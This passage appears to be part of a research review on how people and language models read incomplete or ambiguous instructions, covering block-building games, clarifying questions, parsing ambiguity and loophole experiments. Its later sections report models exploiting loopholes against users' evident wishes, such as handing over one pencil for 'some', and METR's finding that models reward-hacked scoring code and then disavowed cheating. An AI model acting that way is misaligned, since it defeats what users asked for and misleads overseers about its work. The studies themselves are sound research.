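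A player who suspects two rules in such a game can test them with a move that would have a different result under each. The fixed examples of a grid puzzle don't allow this. A near-perfect score on the game therefore shows that a model can discover how it works, but gives little information about which rule the model would have assumed before making any moves.

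## Instructions with a missing detail or two possible parses

Most everyday requests are instructions with no examples, unlike grid puzzles, which show only examples. If the writer leaves something out, the reader has to fill it in or, where possible, ask.

### Blocks with no stated colour or height

The block-building game by Bila and colleagues, whose speakers are Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, tests both responses. The default is to repeat the colour or height from the previous step. For instance, after a stack of three green blocks, "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one" would mean a stack of three yellow blocks.

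A session contains 40 instructions, 20 from each speaker. Eight of each speaker's instructions are complete, six lack a colour and six lack a number. After each attempt, the builder sees the structure that the speaker meant. Pia always means the default, but in eight of Lisa's twelve incomplete instructions, she wants a different colour or a stack one block taller or shorter than the last. Bila and colleagues ran 30 sessions with each of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

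The human data come from an experiment by Naszádi and colleagues, which *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) describes in full. Eighty people in the UK took part, believing that two earlier participants had written the instructions. They built the default structure in 86.3% of their 1,920 attempts at incomplete instructions. Of the other 264 attempts, 151 were building mistakes, such as a gap between two stacks, and 113 were guesses at another colour or height. Excluding the building mistakes raises the default rate to 93.6%.

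These human totals combine the two speakers, so the last column of the table averages each model's rates across both speakers. The models' rates appear to include building mistakes as departures from the default.

| Builder | Default with Pia | Default with Lisa | Both speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 88.5% |
| People | – | – | 86.3% |
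| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 79.4% |

People fall within the range of the models. They also guessed less often with Pia than with Lisa, so they must have guessed in less than 6% of their attempts at Pia's incomplete instructions. People and all three models therefore share this default, and the models showed it without examples of how to fill the gap.

### When the default keeps failing

GPT-5.1 and Gemini moved away from the default with Lisa, while Claude kept to it. When Lisa leaves out a colour, she means the default a third of the time and each of the four other colours about a sixth of the time. When she leaves out a height, she is about equally likely to mean the same height, one block more or one block fewer. A builder who can't ask gains nothing on average by guessing instead of using the default, so Claude's persistence isn't necessarily a failure to learn, and a change in choices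 is weak evidence that a model has understood Lisa.

The builders' confidence ratings, given from 1 to 4 after each structure, are a better sign. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. All three models' ratings stayed above 3.85 on complete instructions from either speaker, so the drop for Lisa was limited to her incomplete instructions. People showed the same pattern with a larger gap. Their confidence fell over time with Lisa and rose with Pia, and GPT-5.1 came closest to matching this.

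When Pia came after Lisa, Gemini's responses still showed suspicion of her. Bila and colleagues describe this as atypical of people, but Mayn found some of it in people too, who were less confident in Pia after working with Lisa.

Claude adapted less than the average person, but some people adapt as little. In a related experiment by Mayn, 97 people worked out which of three coloured shapes a speaker meant, and about a quarter of them did not adjust to a less helpful speaker. The three models may be more sensitive than most models, because Bila and colleagues chose them using a pilot and dropped Grok-4.1 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose confidence stayed at the maximum even when the instructions were incomplete.

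After each session, the models compared the two speakers. They described Pia as easier to follow and Lisa as leaving out more, although both had left out a detail equally often. The speakers differed in how reliably a builder could guess what was missing.

People interpret an ambiguous message differently depending on who they think sent it, even before they get any feedback. In other experiments by Mayn, participants read a message more literally when they believed a four-year-old had chosen it than when they thought an adult had. They did the same with messages supposedly from ChatGPT, even though they rated its communication skills highly when asked directly. A study that presents its prompts as another person's instructions may therefore get different readings from one that presents them as a computer's output.

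### Asking instead of guessing

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and a question cost 5. If a builder has a probability *p* of being right without asking, the expected score is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

A builder who asks and then builds correctly scores 5, so asking raises the expected score when *p* is below 75%. The default is always right with Pia, so asking her questions loses points. With Lisa, the default is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so asking her gives a much higher expected score.

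Over the 24 incomplete instructions, a builder who asked only Lisa would score 180 points. One who always asked would score 120, and one who always relied on the default would score 80. A builder who can't tell the speakers apart should therefore always ask.

| Model | Average questions to Pia | Average questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
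| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to asking only Lisa. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had distinguished the speakers best, hardly asked anything. It also got fewer than 80% of the structures right, which is the score a builder would get by following the default without mistakes. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail.

Bila and colleagues report that people asked questions on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. These percentages cover only the 40 participants who asked at least one question, and they count the complete instructions too. According to Mayn, all 517 questions concerned incomplete instructions, which makes it possible to calculate rates comparable to the models':

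| Group | Asked about Pia's incomplete instructions | Asked about Lisa's incomplete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked at least once | 45.8% | 61.9% |
| All 80 people | 22.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 79% |

Half of the 80 participants never asked about the missing details, much like GPT-5.1, while the other half asked about more than half of them. The overall average therefore describes neither group well.

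The gap between the speakers is 8 percentage points both for Claude and for all 80 people. Bila and colleagues call both Claude and Gemini "partner-blind", but the term fits Gemini better. But the evidence on Claude is limited. The models asked 168 questions in total, which implies only four sessions per model, and Claude's gap comes from asking Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34.

People and models also had different reasons to ask. People knew that nobody would answer, and asking took only the effort of typing the question. Their questions show where they felt unsure, but not how often they would interrupt someone for an answer. The models received a correct answer to each question but lost points for asking. When a pilot removed this penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so the rates at which they asked reflect the penalty as well as their uncertainty.

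### Ambiguous references in building dialogues

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied about 100 dialogues from the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and typed instructions to another, the builder. The dialogues contained 40 ambiguous references, such as a "this" or "that" with two possible referents. The architect was there to answer questions, but a clarifying question came up near only one of these references.

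The builders did ask about other things. The same dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions, typically about the goal, such as "both sides or just this one?" Many of the ambiguous references were also harmless. For example, a builder who reads "yeah, that's fine" doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to.

Other ambiguous references did cause extra work. One builder, told "now the same thing on the other side", went ahead without asking and later had to redo much of the structure. A language model given the same conversation asked whether the architect wanted a mirror image. The models, which included Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, generally asked more than people did about ambiguous references and less about the goal. Prompting or training models to reason first seemed to make their questions more frequent and more relevant, although only one person judged the relevance.

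The human builders' reluctance to ask questions makes sense because the architect could watch and correct them. They often built something and then asked "like that?", so nobody had to spell out the alternatives. In the game with Pia and Lisa, a wrong structure was final. How often people ask therefore probably depends on how easily they can undo a mistake, and whether a model that asks more than they do is useful or a nuisance may depend on the setting.

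### An unstated meaning of "not"

The missing detail can also be a convention for interpreting the instruction. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules containing the word "not". Suppose A is true if B is not, and B is true if A is not. These rules have two consistent solutions, one where only A is true and one where only B is true. Under one convention in logic, A counts as true because it is true in at least one solution. Under another, A does not count as true because it isn't true in both, and under a third, A is undefined.

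When the prompt named no convention, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer on all 120 items. They gave a definite answer when the consistent solutions agreed, and replied that the answer could not be determined when the solutions differed or none existed. The conventions give the same answer on 30 of the items, so only the other 90 are evidence of a shared default. Three smaller models with public weights had no consistent default. Bao and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether the two leading models also agree with human readers.

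### Made-up words without examples

An instruction in an unknown language could mean almost anything. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) asked 30 people to respond with rows of coloured circles to seven such instructions, including "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif". Participants saw no examples and could choose from six colours. The researchers told them there were several reasonable answers.

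Even so, 17 of the 29 participants in the analysis responded in the same way, combining three defaults. They used one circle per word, put the circles in the order of the words, and gave each word a different colour as its meaning. If "fep" was red and "wif" was blue, "fep wif" was a red circle followed by a blue one.

Seventeen of the 29 participants followed all three defaults. That is a clear majority for such an open task, but the share in the wider population could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%. Two participants picked at random would both follow all three only about a third of the time.

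Another experiment used deliberately ambiguous examples. Participants learned that "dax" meant red and had to say what "zup" meant. With only red and blue available, 20 of 22 gave it a meaning other than red. Participants did this less often after seeing examples in which words shared a colour, or when they had six colours to choose from, so people treat these defaults as expectations that evidence can override. When every available colour already had a name, participants had to either reuse a colour or give the new word a more complicated meaning. Their responses split evenly, which shows that people can share two defaults and still disagree when the defaults conflict.

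The defaults also affected people's mistakes when they did have examples. In another experiment, participants learned words that worked as operations, such as one that repeated the preceding colour three times, and then interpreted new combinations of words. In about a quarter of their errors, they treated every word as the name of a single colour.

### A network trained on people's answers

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared these human responses with those of a neural network. They trained it on a stream of small made-up languages, each with a randomly generated grammar. For each language, the network saw some examples and had to carry out a new instruction. In the test, it had to work out the new words by in-context learning. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies the same training method to spatial puzzles.

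With examples, the network gave the answer the grammar required 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. Their errors were less similar, with the network treating each word as a single colour in 56.3% of its errors and people doing so in 24.4% of theirs. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in the training, at about the rate people made them.

For the task without examples, they trained the network on the participants' own responses:

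| Response pattern | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Circles in the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| A different response to each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| All three defaults | 58.6% | 65.0% |

The network reproduced the common human pattern and slightly exaggerated it. Since it had learned from people's answers, this doesn't show that a network would arrive at the same defaults independently. To check that it had not merely memorised individuals, Lake and Baroni trained it on about four-fifths of the participants and had it predict the others' answers. It did so much better than a version trained only on grammatically correct answers. Gemma showed the same contrast in the "wudsy" task.

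The network is also much narrower than a language model, because it trained on this kind of task and not on ordinary text. English text contains plenty of evidence that different words usually mean different things, so a language model might well learn some of these defaults without seeing any participants' answers. The network's results can't show whether a language model would do so.

### Two nouns for one clause

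An instruction with two possible parses may include every detail, but its grammar doesn't show how the parts fit together. The best direct comparison of people and models on parsing uses ordinary sentences. In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man may have the beard. Linguists call "son" the higher noun and "man" the lower one, after their positions in a diagram of the sentence.

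Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues wrote 96 sets of such sentences for *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (2025). They put questions such as "Who had a beard?" to 65 native English speakers and three models from 2024. Each set also had two versions in which one answer was more plausible. For instance, replacing "man" with "woman" makes the son more likely to be the one with a beard.

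| Respondent | Higher noun, ambiguous sentences | Plausible answer when it is the higher noun | Plausible answer when it is the lower noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.8% | 64.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 74.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.7% | 57.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4% | 72.6% | 100% |

In English, people and models both tend to choose the lower noun, and models do so somewhat more often. If people and GPT-4o each chose independently at their overall rates, GPT-4o would match a randomly chosen person 64% of the time, slightly more often than two people would match each other (61%). The overall rates don't show whether people and models choose the higher noun in the same sentences.

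The order of the answers affected choices more than whether a person or a model was answering. Claude chose the higher noun 8.4% of the time when it was listed first and 23.2% when it was listed second. GPT-4o and Llama shifted in the same direction, by about 10 percentage points. When the higher noun was listed second, all three models came within 7 percentage points of people, who saw the two orders equally often.

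The results only partly support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that models follow world knowledge rigidly while people are more flexible. People chose the implausible reading, such as the woman being the one with the beard, 36% of the time, and Llama chose it 42.5% of the time. The models were close to perfect only when plausibility and the preference for the lower noun favored the same answer.

### Attachment in other languages

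Earlier studies found that speakers of English and Chinese prefer the lower noun, while speakers of Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish prefer the higher one. Lee and colleagues tested the models in all six languages. The table gives the share of ambiguous sentences in which each model chose the higher noun, averaged over three answer orders.

| Language | Preference in earlier studies of people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
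|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Lower noun | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Chinese | Lower noun | 7% | 12% | 26% |
| Japanese | Higher noun | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Korean | Higher noun | 14% | 28% | 41% |
| Russian | Higher noun | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Spanish | Higher noun | 25% | 40% | 56% |

The models seem to have picked up some of the difference between languages, although Lee and colleagues read these results as a general preference for the lower noun that ignores it. GPT-4o and Llama chose the higher noun more often in each of the four languages where people are supposed to prefer it than in English or Chinese, and Claude did the same except in Korean. But the models still usually chose the higher noun less than 50% of the time in those four languages, so the difference was mostly not enough to reverse their preference.

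Lee and colleagues tested people only in English, so the human evidence for the other languages is weaker. It comes from earlier studies that used different sentences and participants. The order of the answers also strongly affected the results in some languages. In Korean, Llama chose the higher noun 55% of the time when it was listed first and 23% when it was listed second.

### Ambiguous sentences and ambiguous instructions

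The sentences about the beard are ambiguous inputs, so the results don't measure agreement about which task a prompt intends.

The same grammar can still make the task ambiguous when it appears in an instruction. "Invite the assistant of the manager who spoke yesterday" may mean that the assistant spoke or that the manager did. These readings set different tasks and may lead to different guests. Single words such as "some" and "and/or" can also give an instruction more than one meaning.

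The English results suggest that most people and all three models would look for the manager who spoke. This is a prediction, because Lee and colleagues did not test instructions, and a reader of an instruction can also consider its purpose. Someone who knows that the assistant gave a talk yesterday would probably invite that assistant, whichever reading they usually prefer. Without such a clue, a Spanish speaker making the same request in Spanish may well mean the assistant who spoke, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably still look for the manager.

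## Recognising the intended reading and acting on another

A model told to invite "the assistant of the manager who spoke yesterday" may invite the wrong person even if it understood who was meant. Concluding that it misread the request assumes that a reader acts on the reading it thinks was intended. A secretary who dislikes the assistant, for example, might know exactly who was meant, invite someone else and say the wording was ambiguous.

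In experiments like AmbiBench, it is fairly safe to assume that people act on the reading they think was intended, because nobody gains by labelling a sentence about a hiker Y instead of X. The assumption is less safe when one reading suits the reader better. A model can also act on the intended reading without being able to state it, as text-davinci-002 did when it labelled sentences well but couldn't name the task.

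### "Some" read as one

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. A loophole here is a reading that fits the words of a request but not what the person wanted. In the first experiment, they told the model that it had a number of objects, such as 100 pencils, and could hand them over through a robotic system. It had to keep as many as possible but also give them when requested. A user then asked for "some of your pencils". In logic, "some" means at least one, so a single pencil satisfies the wording, but people who want one pencil normally ask for one.

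When asked in a separate prompt, without the goal, whether the user wanted one object or more than one, all the large models answered "more than one" every time. But when the prompt included the goal, Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one even when it had 10,000. An experimenter who saw only how many objects the models gave would have concluded that both usually took "some" to mean one.

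Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one object but hardly increased the number when it had more to give. Most of the other models gave more as their supply grew. The two models that used the loophole were no more generous with plentiful or cheap objects, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The researchers think people would be more generous with such objects, but they didn't test any people.

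Counting a response as a loophole only if the model gives away a single object is a crude measure. With 100 objects, Llama gave away 1.7 on average. If it gave away just one object in about two-thirds of those trials too, it averaged about three in the rest, and a user who asked for "some" of 100 pencils might find three nearly as stingy as one.

It is also unclear whether Llama considered the user's meaning when it chose. The published example of its reasoning describes "some" as ambiguous but typically implying a small quantity, then settles on the smallest. It doesn't mention that the user probably wanted several. The evidence that Llama could recognise this meaning comes from a separate conversation that didn't include the goal. Choi and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its behaviour.

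### Rules bracketed to suit the payoff

The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", without commas. Suppose clients who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity pay 30% tax, and everyone else pays 10%. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30% if the donation is enough by itself, but 10% if living in Texas is required in either case. The model acted as a tax agent trying to keep the bill low, or as a card player trying to score the most points.

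Each example had a twin with the two amounts swapped, so the other bracketing became the profitable one. A model that always brackets the same way or guesses gets the better amount half the time. A model that does consistently better must be changing its reading to suit the payoff, or ignoring the rule. The researchers checked for the second possibility by including cases in which both bracketings gave the worse amount. The large models usually accepted the worse amount in these cases, and Claude did so in 93% of the card games and 99.9% of the tax cases.

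The table shows the paper's scores rescaled so that 50% is what a fixed reading or a guess would score, and 100% means always getting the better amount. The last column shows how often each model answered that the government would prefer the client to pay more tax.

| Model | Better amount, card game | Better amount, tax | Government prefers higher tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.8% | 60.8% | 37.7% |
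| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 56.6% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 56.1% | 39.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.0% | 68.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.4% | 57.9% | 7.3% |

If Claude otherwise kept to one bracketing, its 69.8% means it picked the reading to suit the payoff in about 40% of the card games. In one published example, it works out that its card earns 10 points, notices that another bracketing would give 90, and claims the 90. Llama's rate in the card game was not significantly different from 50%, even though it used the loophole in "some" so often. So how often a model uses one kind of loophole is a poor guide to how often it uses another.

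These results are less direct evidence about the hidden premise than those for "some", because the researchers asked which outcome the other party would prefer, not which bracketing the rule's author had in mind. All five models in the table answered that a card player's opponent would want the player to get fewer points, but they could have answered this without parsing the rule. On tax, most of the models' answers were that the government would prefer the lower amount, often because high rates might harm the economy or encourage avoidance. In those cases the models may have seen no conflict. The experiment shows that the models' readings change with the payoff, but not that the models recognised one reading as intended and then rejected it.

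### Loopholes in everyday stories

The third experiment used 36 stories that the cognitive scientist Sophie Bridgers and colleagues wrote for research on people. In one, someone asks a worker to fill the printer with "some paper". The model had to choose between filling the printer, adding one sheet and refusing. The person asking could be the worker's boss, coworker or subordinate. Only three of the stories depend on the word "some", and the others include requests such as "Can you do the dishes?"

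Llama 70B and Gemini again tended to choose the loophole more often than other models. Versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which had mostly given away several objects in the first experiment, chose the loophole in some of the stories. Choi and colleagues suggest that the list of options may have led these models to consider each option more closely. One of them reasoned that washing three of the dirty dishes "might be a compromise".

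When asked what the other person wanted, Claude chose the cooperative action 96% of the time, Llama 70B 92% and GPT-4o 90%. The ordinary Qwen models were less reliable, and for four of them the paper gives figures for both meaning and action:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Said the loophole was what the person wanted | Chose the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| 7B | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 14B | 21.5% | 28.9% |
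| 32B | 19.7% | 32.4% |

Misreading could account for most of the loopholes these models chose. For the 32B model, it could explain up to about three-fifths, if the model misread the same stories in which it chose loopholes. The rest look like cases where the model chose an action that it would not have said was wanted. The share left unexplained is greatest for the largest of the four models, although the 72B model did not continue the rise in loophole choices.

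### How people use and judge loopholes

People, too, can recognise the intended reading and act on another, and they do so from an early age. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'* (2025) describes a child who was told to hold hands while crossing the road and held their own hand. Another, told not to go outside alone, took the dog. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, 260 parents reported on 425 children, and such behaviour was frequent and varied.

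*Learning Loopholes*, a set of four studies with 733 participants, found that loophole behaviour emerges at around five or six. According to Scientific American, one of these studies asked 108 children how much trouble a child in a story would get into. Four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as disobedience, while children aged five to eight expected less. By eight, children could reliably invent loopholes on request. To invent a loophole, a child has to know what the parent meant.

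Children also expect loopholes to depend on goals. *Following the Letter or Spirit*, a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, reports that children predicted obedience 90% of the time when the child in the story wanted the same thing as the parent. When the child's and parent's goals conflicted, they predicted obedience 46% of the time, and loopholes and refusal about 27% of the time each.

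Whether a loophole seems worthwhile also depends on the situation. *Skirting the Sacred* replicated the finding that people judge loopholes less harshly than refusal, but also showed that they judge loopholes more harshly in moral contexts. Choi and colleagues cite evidence from Bridgers's team that people's use of loopholes depends on who has power over whom. The models showed no consistent difference between requests from a boss and requests from a subordinate.

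*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children and Large Language Models* (Murthy et al., 2023) found that some models, like children, expected people to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing. But the models struggled to invent loopholes, and their abilities resembled those of the youngest children in the studies. The judgments about trouble concern other people's behaviour, and someone can think a loophole would go unpunished and still do what was asked.

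Choi and colleagues tested no people, and no directly comparable human data exist. They had to rewrite the 36 stories because people reading the originals judged a character from outside, while the models were asked what they would do themselves. Nobody knows how many pencils adults would give away under the same instructions. Many might treat the task as a game and hand over one, so Llama's 66% is not evidence that it behaves differently from people.

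### A goal supplied by the prompt

The prompt told Llama to keep as many pencils as possible, and the user who asked for some was a character in the same prompt. Giving away one pencil literally satisfies both instructions and may be what the prompt's writer wanted. So the experiment shows that models can use a loophole when they have a reason to, but not how often they would without one. Repeating the request with no goal would show how much of the 66% the goal explains.

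*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) is limited evidence about unprompted behaviour for the same reason. Its models were told to search old versions of real regulations for loopholes that regulators later closed.

The objection limits the result but doesn't make it irrelevant. A shop could easily tell its customer service model to keep refunds low, which would create the same conflict when a customer asks for help. Models have also acted against users' known wishes when the prompt contained no rival goal. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. But METR's examples involve flawed scoring and test setups, so they don't show how often a model would exploit an ambiguous request.

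Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used messages closer to ordinary conversation. Each message shared something the sender had made, such as a birdhouse, and an earlier sentence showed whether the sender wanted appreciation or criticism. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six small and medium-sized models just before they replied. The probe identified the sender's wish perfectly, even with phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance on the new phrasings.

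Three of the six models nevertheless offered unrequested feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies to senders who wanted appreciation, and the other three did so in 7% to 18%. When a signal related to the sender's wish was added to Qwen2.5-3B's internal activity, its rate fell from 35% to 2%, so the model was able to respond as the sender wanted.

No planted goal explains these replies, and they don't look like a deliberate choice either. A probe shows only that a model contains information, not that it would state it if asked. The habit of offering feedback may have overridden that information. GPT-5.1 showed a similar split in the block-building game, where its confidence fell with Literal Lisa but it asked her no questions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes having a wrong belief about the world from having a correct one and not acting on it.

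No published study appears to have repeated the loophole experiments on models from 2026. The newest model that Choi and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, and the six models in Kwon's main comparison are older, so the rates may be quite different for current models. One clear case would be enough to show that a model can identify one reading and act on another, and Llama's answers about "some" come close to being one.

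### Asking about meaning and action separately

Researchers studying agreement should therefore ask separately what the writer meant and what the respondent would do. They should ask the two questions in separate conversations, or of separate groups of people, because answering one may influence the answer to the other. The rest of the prompt, including any goal, should stay the same. Choi and colleagues removed the goal when they asked about meaning, so their comparison changed two things.

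For the request for pencils, half of the people and half of the model runs could be asked how many pencils the user wanted, and the rest how many they would give. Asking both questions with and without the goal would make four conditions. If people and a model agree about the meaning but give different numbers, they disagree about how to treat the user. In that case, teaching the model what people mean by "some" would not help, but asking for five pencils might.

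When it is impractical to ask respondents what they think the prompt means, swapping the payoffs, as in the card game, gives a partial check. If a respondent's reading stays the same after the swap, it is probably their default. If it changes, the answers reflect what the respondent stood to gain and aren't evidence of what they took the prompt to mean.

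## Base models and feedback-trained models compared

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback-trained models' default readings are closer to people's than base models' are. They might be closer because people write and rate answers during feedback training. The evidence is mixed partly because "closer" can mean either that a model chooses the majority reading more often or that its spread of answers is more like people's. These can conflict, because a model that always chooses the majority reading matches a randomly chosen person more often than one that copies people's split, even though its answers don't vary as people's do.

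A clean test would give the same prompt to the same model before and after feedback training, and compare both sets of answers with people's answers to that prompt. Most published comparisons lack at least one of these elements.

### Sentence pairs and surface features

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from Si and colleagues, who compared davinci with text-davinci-002 in January 2023. They used reviews, toxic and harmless online comments, pairs of sentences in which the first may entail the second, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. In each case, the sixteen labelled examples were consistent with predicting either the dataset's own label or another feature, such as length.

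Both models followed sentiment in the reviews, and neither had a clear preference in the comments. On the sentence pairs and the questions, davinci tended to follow surface features, such as whether every word of one text also appeared in the other, while text-davinci-002 followed entailment or the answer to the question. For example, "The dog chased the cat" repeats the words of "The cat chased the dog" but doesn't follow from it, so labeling by shared words and labeling by entailment would give different results for this pair. When the reviews are excluded, davinci followed the dataset's label on an average of 39.5% of disambiguating items, and text-davinci-002 on 59.1%.

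However, no people took part, so the dataset's labels stand in for the human reading. The labels were meant to record entailment, but a participant who saw sixteen sentence pairs marked 0 or 1 would have to guess what the numbers meant. One of the competing surface features was whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not". People in the AmbiBench study seemed to notice that kind of word. If they did so here too, a model that followed entailment would agree with them less than one that followed this feature.

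Text-davinci-002's instruction training may also have included similar tasks, as Si and colleagues suggest. Its original training text differed from davinci's too. The result therefore shows that the feedback-trained model was closer to the conventions of these datasets, but people may or may not read the examples that way.

The advantage of text-davinci-002 was clearer when the prompt included an instruction. Naming the dataset's feature made the model follow it 12.2 percentage points more often, and naming the competing feature had an effect of 24.2 points. For davinci, the changes were a rise of 1.6 points and a fall of 2.4. Even so, text-davinci-002 followed the competing feature on only about 55% of items when instructed to, and it kept sorting reviews by sentiment when told to sort them by punctuation.

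### Training on ambiguous examples

The feedback-trained text-davinci-002 also did better than davinci on AmbiBench's twenty-example test. This surprised Tamkin and colleagues because OpenAI had described the feedback training as teaching models to follow instructions, not to resolve ambiguity. They noticed that some of the prompts people wrote for that training contained an instruction followed by a few examples. If some of these prompts were ambiguous, the model could have learned from them to work out which task was meant.

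To find out whether such examples would be enough, they fine-tuned davinci, training it further on 68 series of labelled sentences from each of four AmbiBench tasks, 272 in total. They then tested it on the remaining two tasks, whose features it had not seen in the fine-tuning. They did this three times, testing each pair of features once. Each time, the fine-tuned davinci matched text-davinci-002, and it appeared to do better over the first eight examples.

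A control version of the training varied only one feature in each series. For instance, the sentences might include both animals and humans but only indoor places. Davinci did not improve at all with this training, so practice with the layout and the letters X and Y was not enough.

The experiment shows that a base model can learn to resolve ambiguity without human ratings, since a program chose the tasks and supplied the labels. It doesn't prove that text-davinci-002 learned the same way, because OpenAI did not release that model's training data.

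It also doesn't show that davinci's defaults became more like people's. In the training data, each feature in a pair was the intended one equally often, so the data gave the model no reason to favor negation over proper nouns, as people seem to. A model could learn from such data to switch features quickly when an example contradicts its first prediction, and still make a different first prediction from most people.

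Feedback training helped davinci but hurt the smaller curie. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that a model needs both scale and human feedback to do well. But davinci started from an unusually low score, below curie's. The feedback-trained curie also belonged to an earlier series than the two davinci versions, so the difference may come from training rather than size.

### Implied answers

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested a better-matched pair in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. They gave models 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no without saying it. For example, "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Most models got an item right if they gave the implied word a higher probability than its opposite. Five people answered each item, and they chose the official answer 86.2% of the time on average.

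The pair came from the company Cohere, which trained its 52-billion-parameter base model on instructions to make the "command" model. The table also includes the two GPT-3 models and Flan-T5.

| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere base | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Cohere command | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| davinci (base) | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
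| Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |

Cohere's two models scored nearly the same without examples, but with a single example the instruction-trained one scored almost ten points higher. Ruis and colleagues think the example mainly showed the model the expected format, because examples with random labels worked equally well. A comparison without examples can therefore hide what a model can infer.

The kind of training seems to matter too. Flan-T5 and T0 trained on datasets that each had a single instruction, and they did little better than base models. Cohere's and OpenAI's models trained on examples that each had their own instruction. The evidence here is weaker, because Flan-T5 and T0 are much smaller than the other models, and Cohere and OpenAI kept the details of their training secret. It is also unclear how much human ratings contributed, as opposed to written instructions.

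If people's errors and the models' errors were unrelated, a randomly chosen participant would agree with Cohere's base model on 61% of items after five examples and with the command model on 68%. So the training probably brought the model closer to people. But the task in this study was always clear, and only the replies needed interpreting. Getting better at inferring that someone who wore gloves left no fingerprints may not make a model better at guessing which of two rules a set of labels follows.

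### Llama 2 on logical rules

One comparison on learning a task from examples suggests the opposite. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, the study of invented words such as "wudsy", tested both the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The table shows accuracy in the last quarter of each list.

| Respondent | All rules | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|---|
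| Llama 2 70B, base | 79.4% | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 71.6% | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| People | 83.5% | 93.2% | 79.2% |

The base model's accuracy was closer to people's on both kinds of rules. Even the base version of Llama 2 7B, at 79.9% overall, did better than the 70B chat model.

The two 70B models received different prompts. The base model continued a running text, while the chat model responded to a conversation divided into turns. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct both scored above 81% with the conversation format, so the format alone can't explain the gap, though it might have hurt Llama 2 in particular. Unusable answers don't explain the gap either, because they were very rare and the researchers excluded them.

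These scores also come from late in learning, so they are weak evidence of which rule a model would have guessed first. Loo and colleagues compared some models' answers with people's object by object, but published no such comparison for Llama 2. The chat model may have made more mistakes than the base model yet shared more of them with people, although nothing suggests that it did.

### Giving both versions the same prompt

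Prompt format can have as large an effect as training. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated a study in which people listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "stability". The researchers sorted the responses into four kinds: things one can sense or do, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and word associations. They then measured how closely a model's mix of responses for each noun correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The estimated correlation between two groups of people is 0.97.

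| Version and prompt | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-trained, chat, one example | 0.270 | 0.373 |
| Feedback-trained, chat, three examples | 0.309 | 0.286 |
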